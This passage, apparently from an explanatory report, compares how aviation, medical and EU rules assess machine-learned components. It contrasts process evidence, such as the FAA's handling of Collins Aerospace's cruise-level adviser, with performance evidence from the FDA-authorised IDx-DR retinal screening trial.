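| FDA change plans | A process, with performance tests for each change | Changes outside the plan |
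| AI Act, Article 15 | Stated accuracy, robustness, and backups where suitable | Uses that aren't high-risk; cars and aircraft, except through their own laws |

None of these documents sets a failure rate that a learned component must meet. Aviation's limits for the whole aircraft still apply, and the developer has to work out what they imply for the model. UL 4600 lets the developer set the target but requires them to defend it. Article 15 requires providers to state their system's accuracy in its instructions but sets no minimum.

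All of them also assume that someone has stated what the system is for. Khlaaf argues that the risks of a general-purpose model are intractable to assess without a defined operating envelope, because the model has too many possible uses. A certifier can judge a language model that reads refund requests for one airline, but has no comparable way to certify the same model for any use its users might choose.

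### Process evidence and performance evidence

Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser is an early test of the FAA's approach. It suggests the best cruising altitude to pilots, using a small neural network in place of a much slower conventional algorithm. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, where failures have only minor effects, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and procedure, along with test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy its rules. This settles the method for showing compliance but does not approve a product.

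Most of that evidence is about how Collins built and checked the network. The standard criticism is that a careful process doesn't show how often the resulting system fails, so it "does not amount to assurance", as Bloomfield and Rushby say of recent work on making AI more reliable.

Some steps in aviation's usual process also reveal nothing about a neural network. Testers of conventional flight software measure how much of the code their tests exercise, because an unexercised part may hide a fault. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can score 100 percent on a neural network, because every input exercises practically all of it.

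If engineers trust the original algorithm, the cruise-level adviser is easier to test than a network that looks for pedestrians. They can use the algorithm as a test oracle, running it on as many flights as they like and comparing its answers with the network's to measure the error rate.

Medical regulators have approved products on performance evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and decides, without a doctor's interpretation, whether to refer the patient. The company tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. Among those with usable results, it detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, or 87 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 82 to 91), and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't, or 90 percent. The authorisation doesn't cover some groups, including pregnant women and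 people who have had laser treatment on their eyes.

This evidence directly answers the critics' question, and a clinic can use it to decide whether missing one case in eight is acceptable for a screening test that patients will repeat. But it covers only one version of the software and the kinds of patients in the trial.
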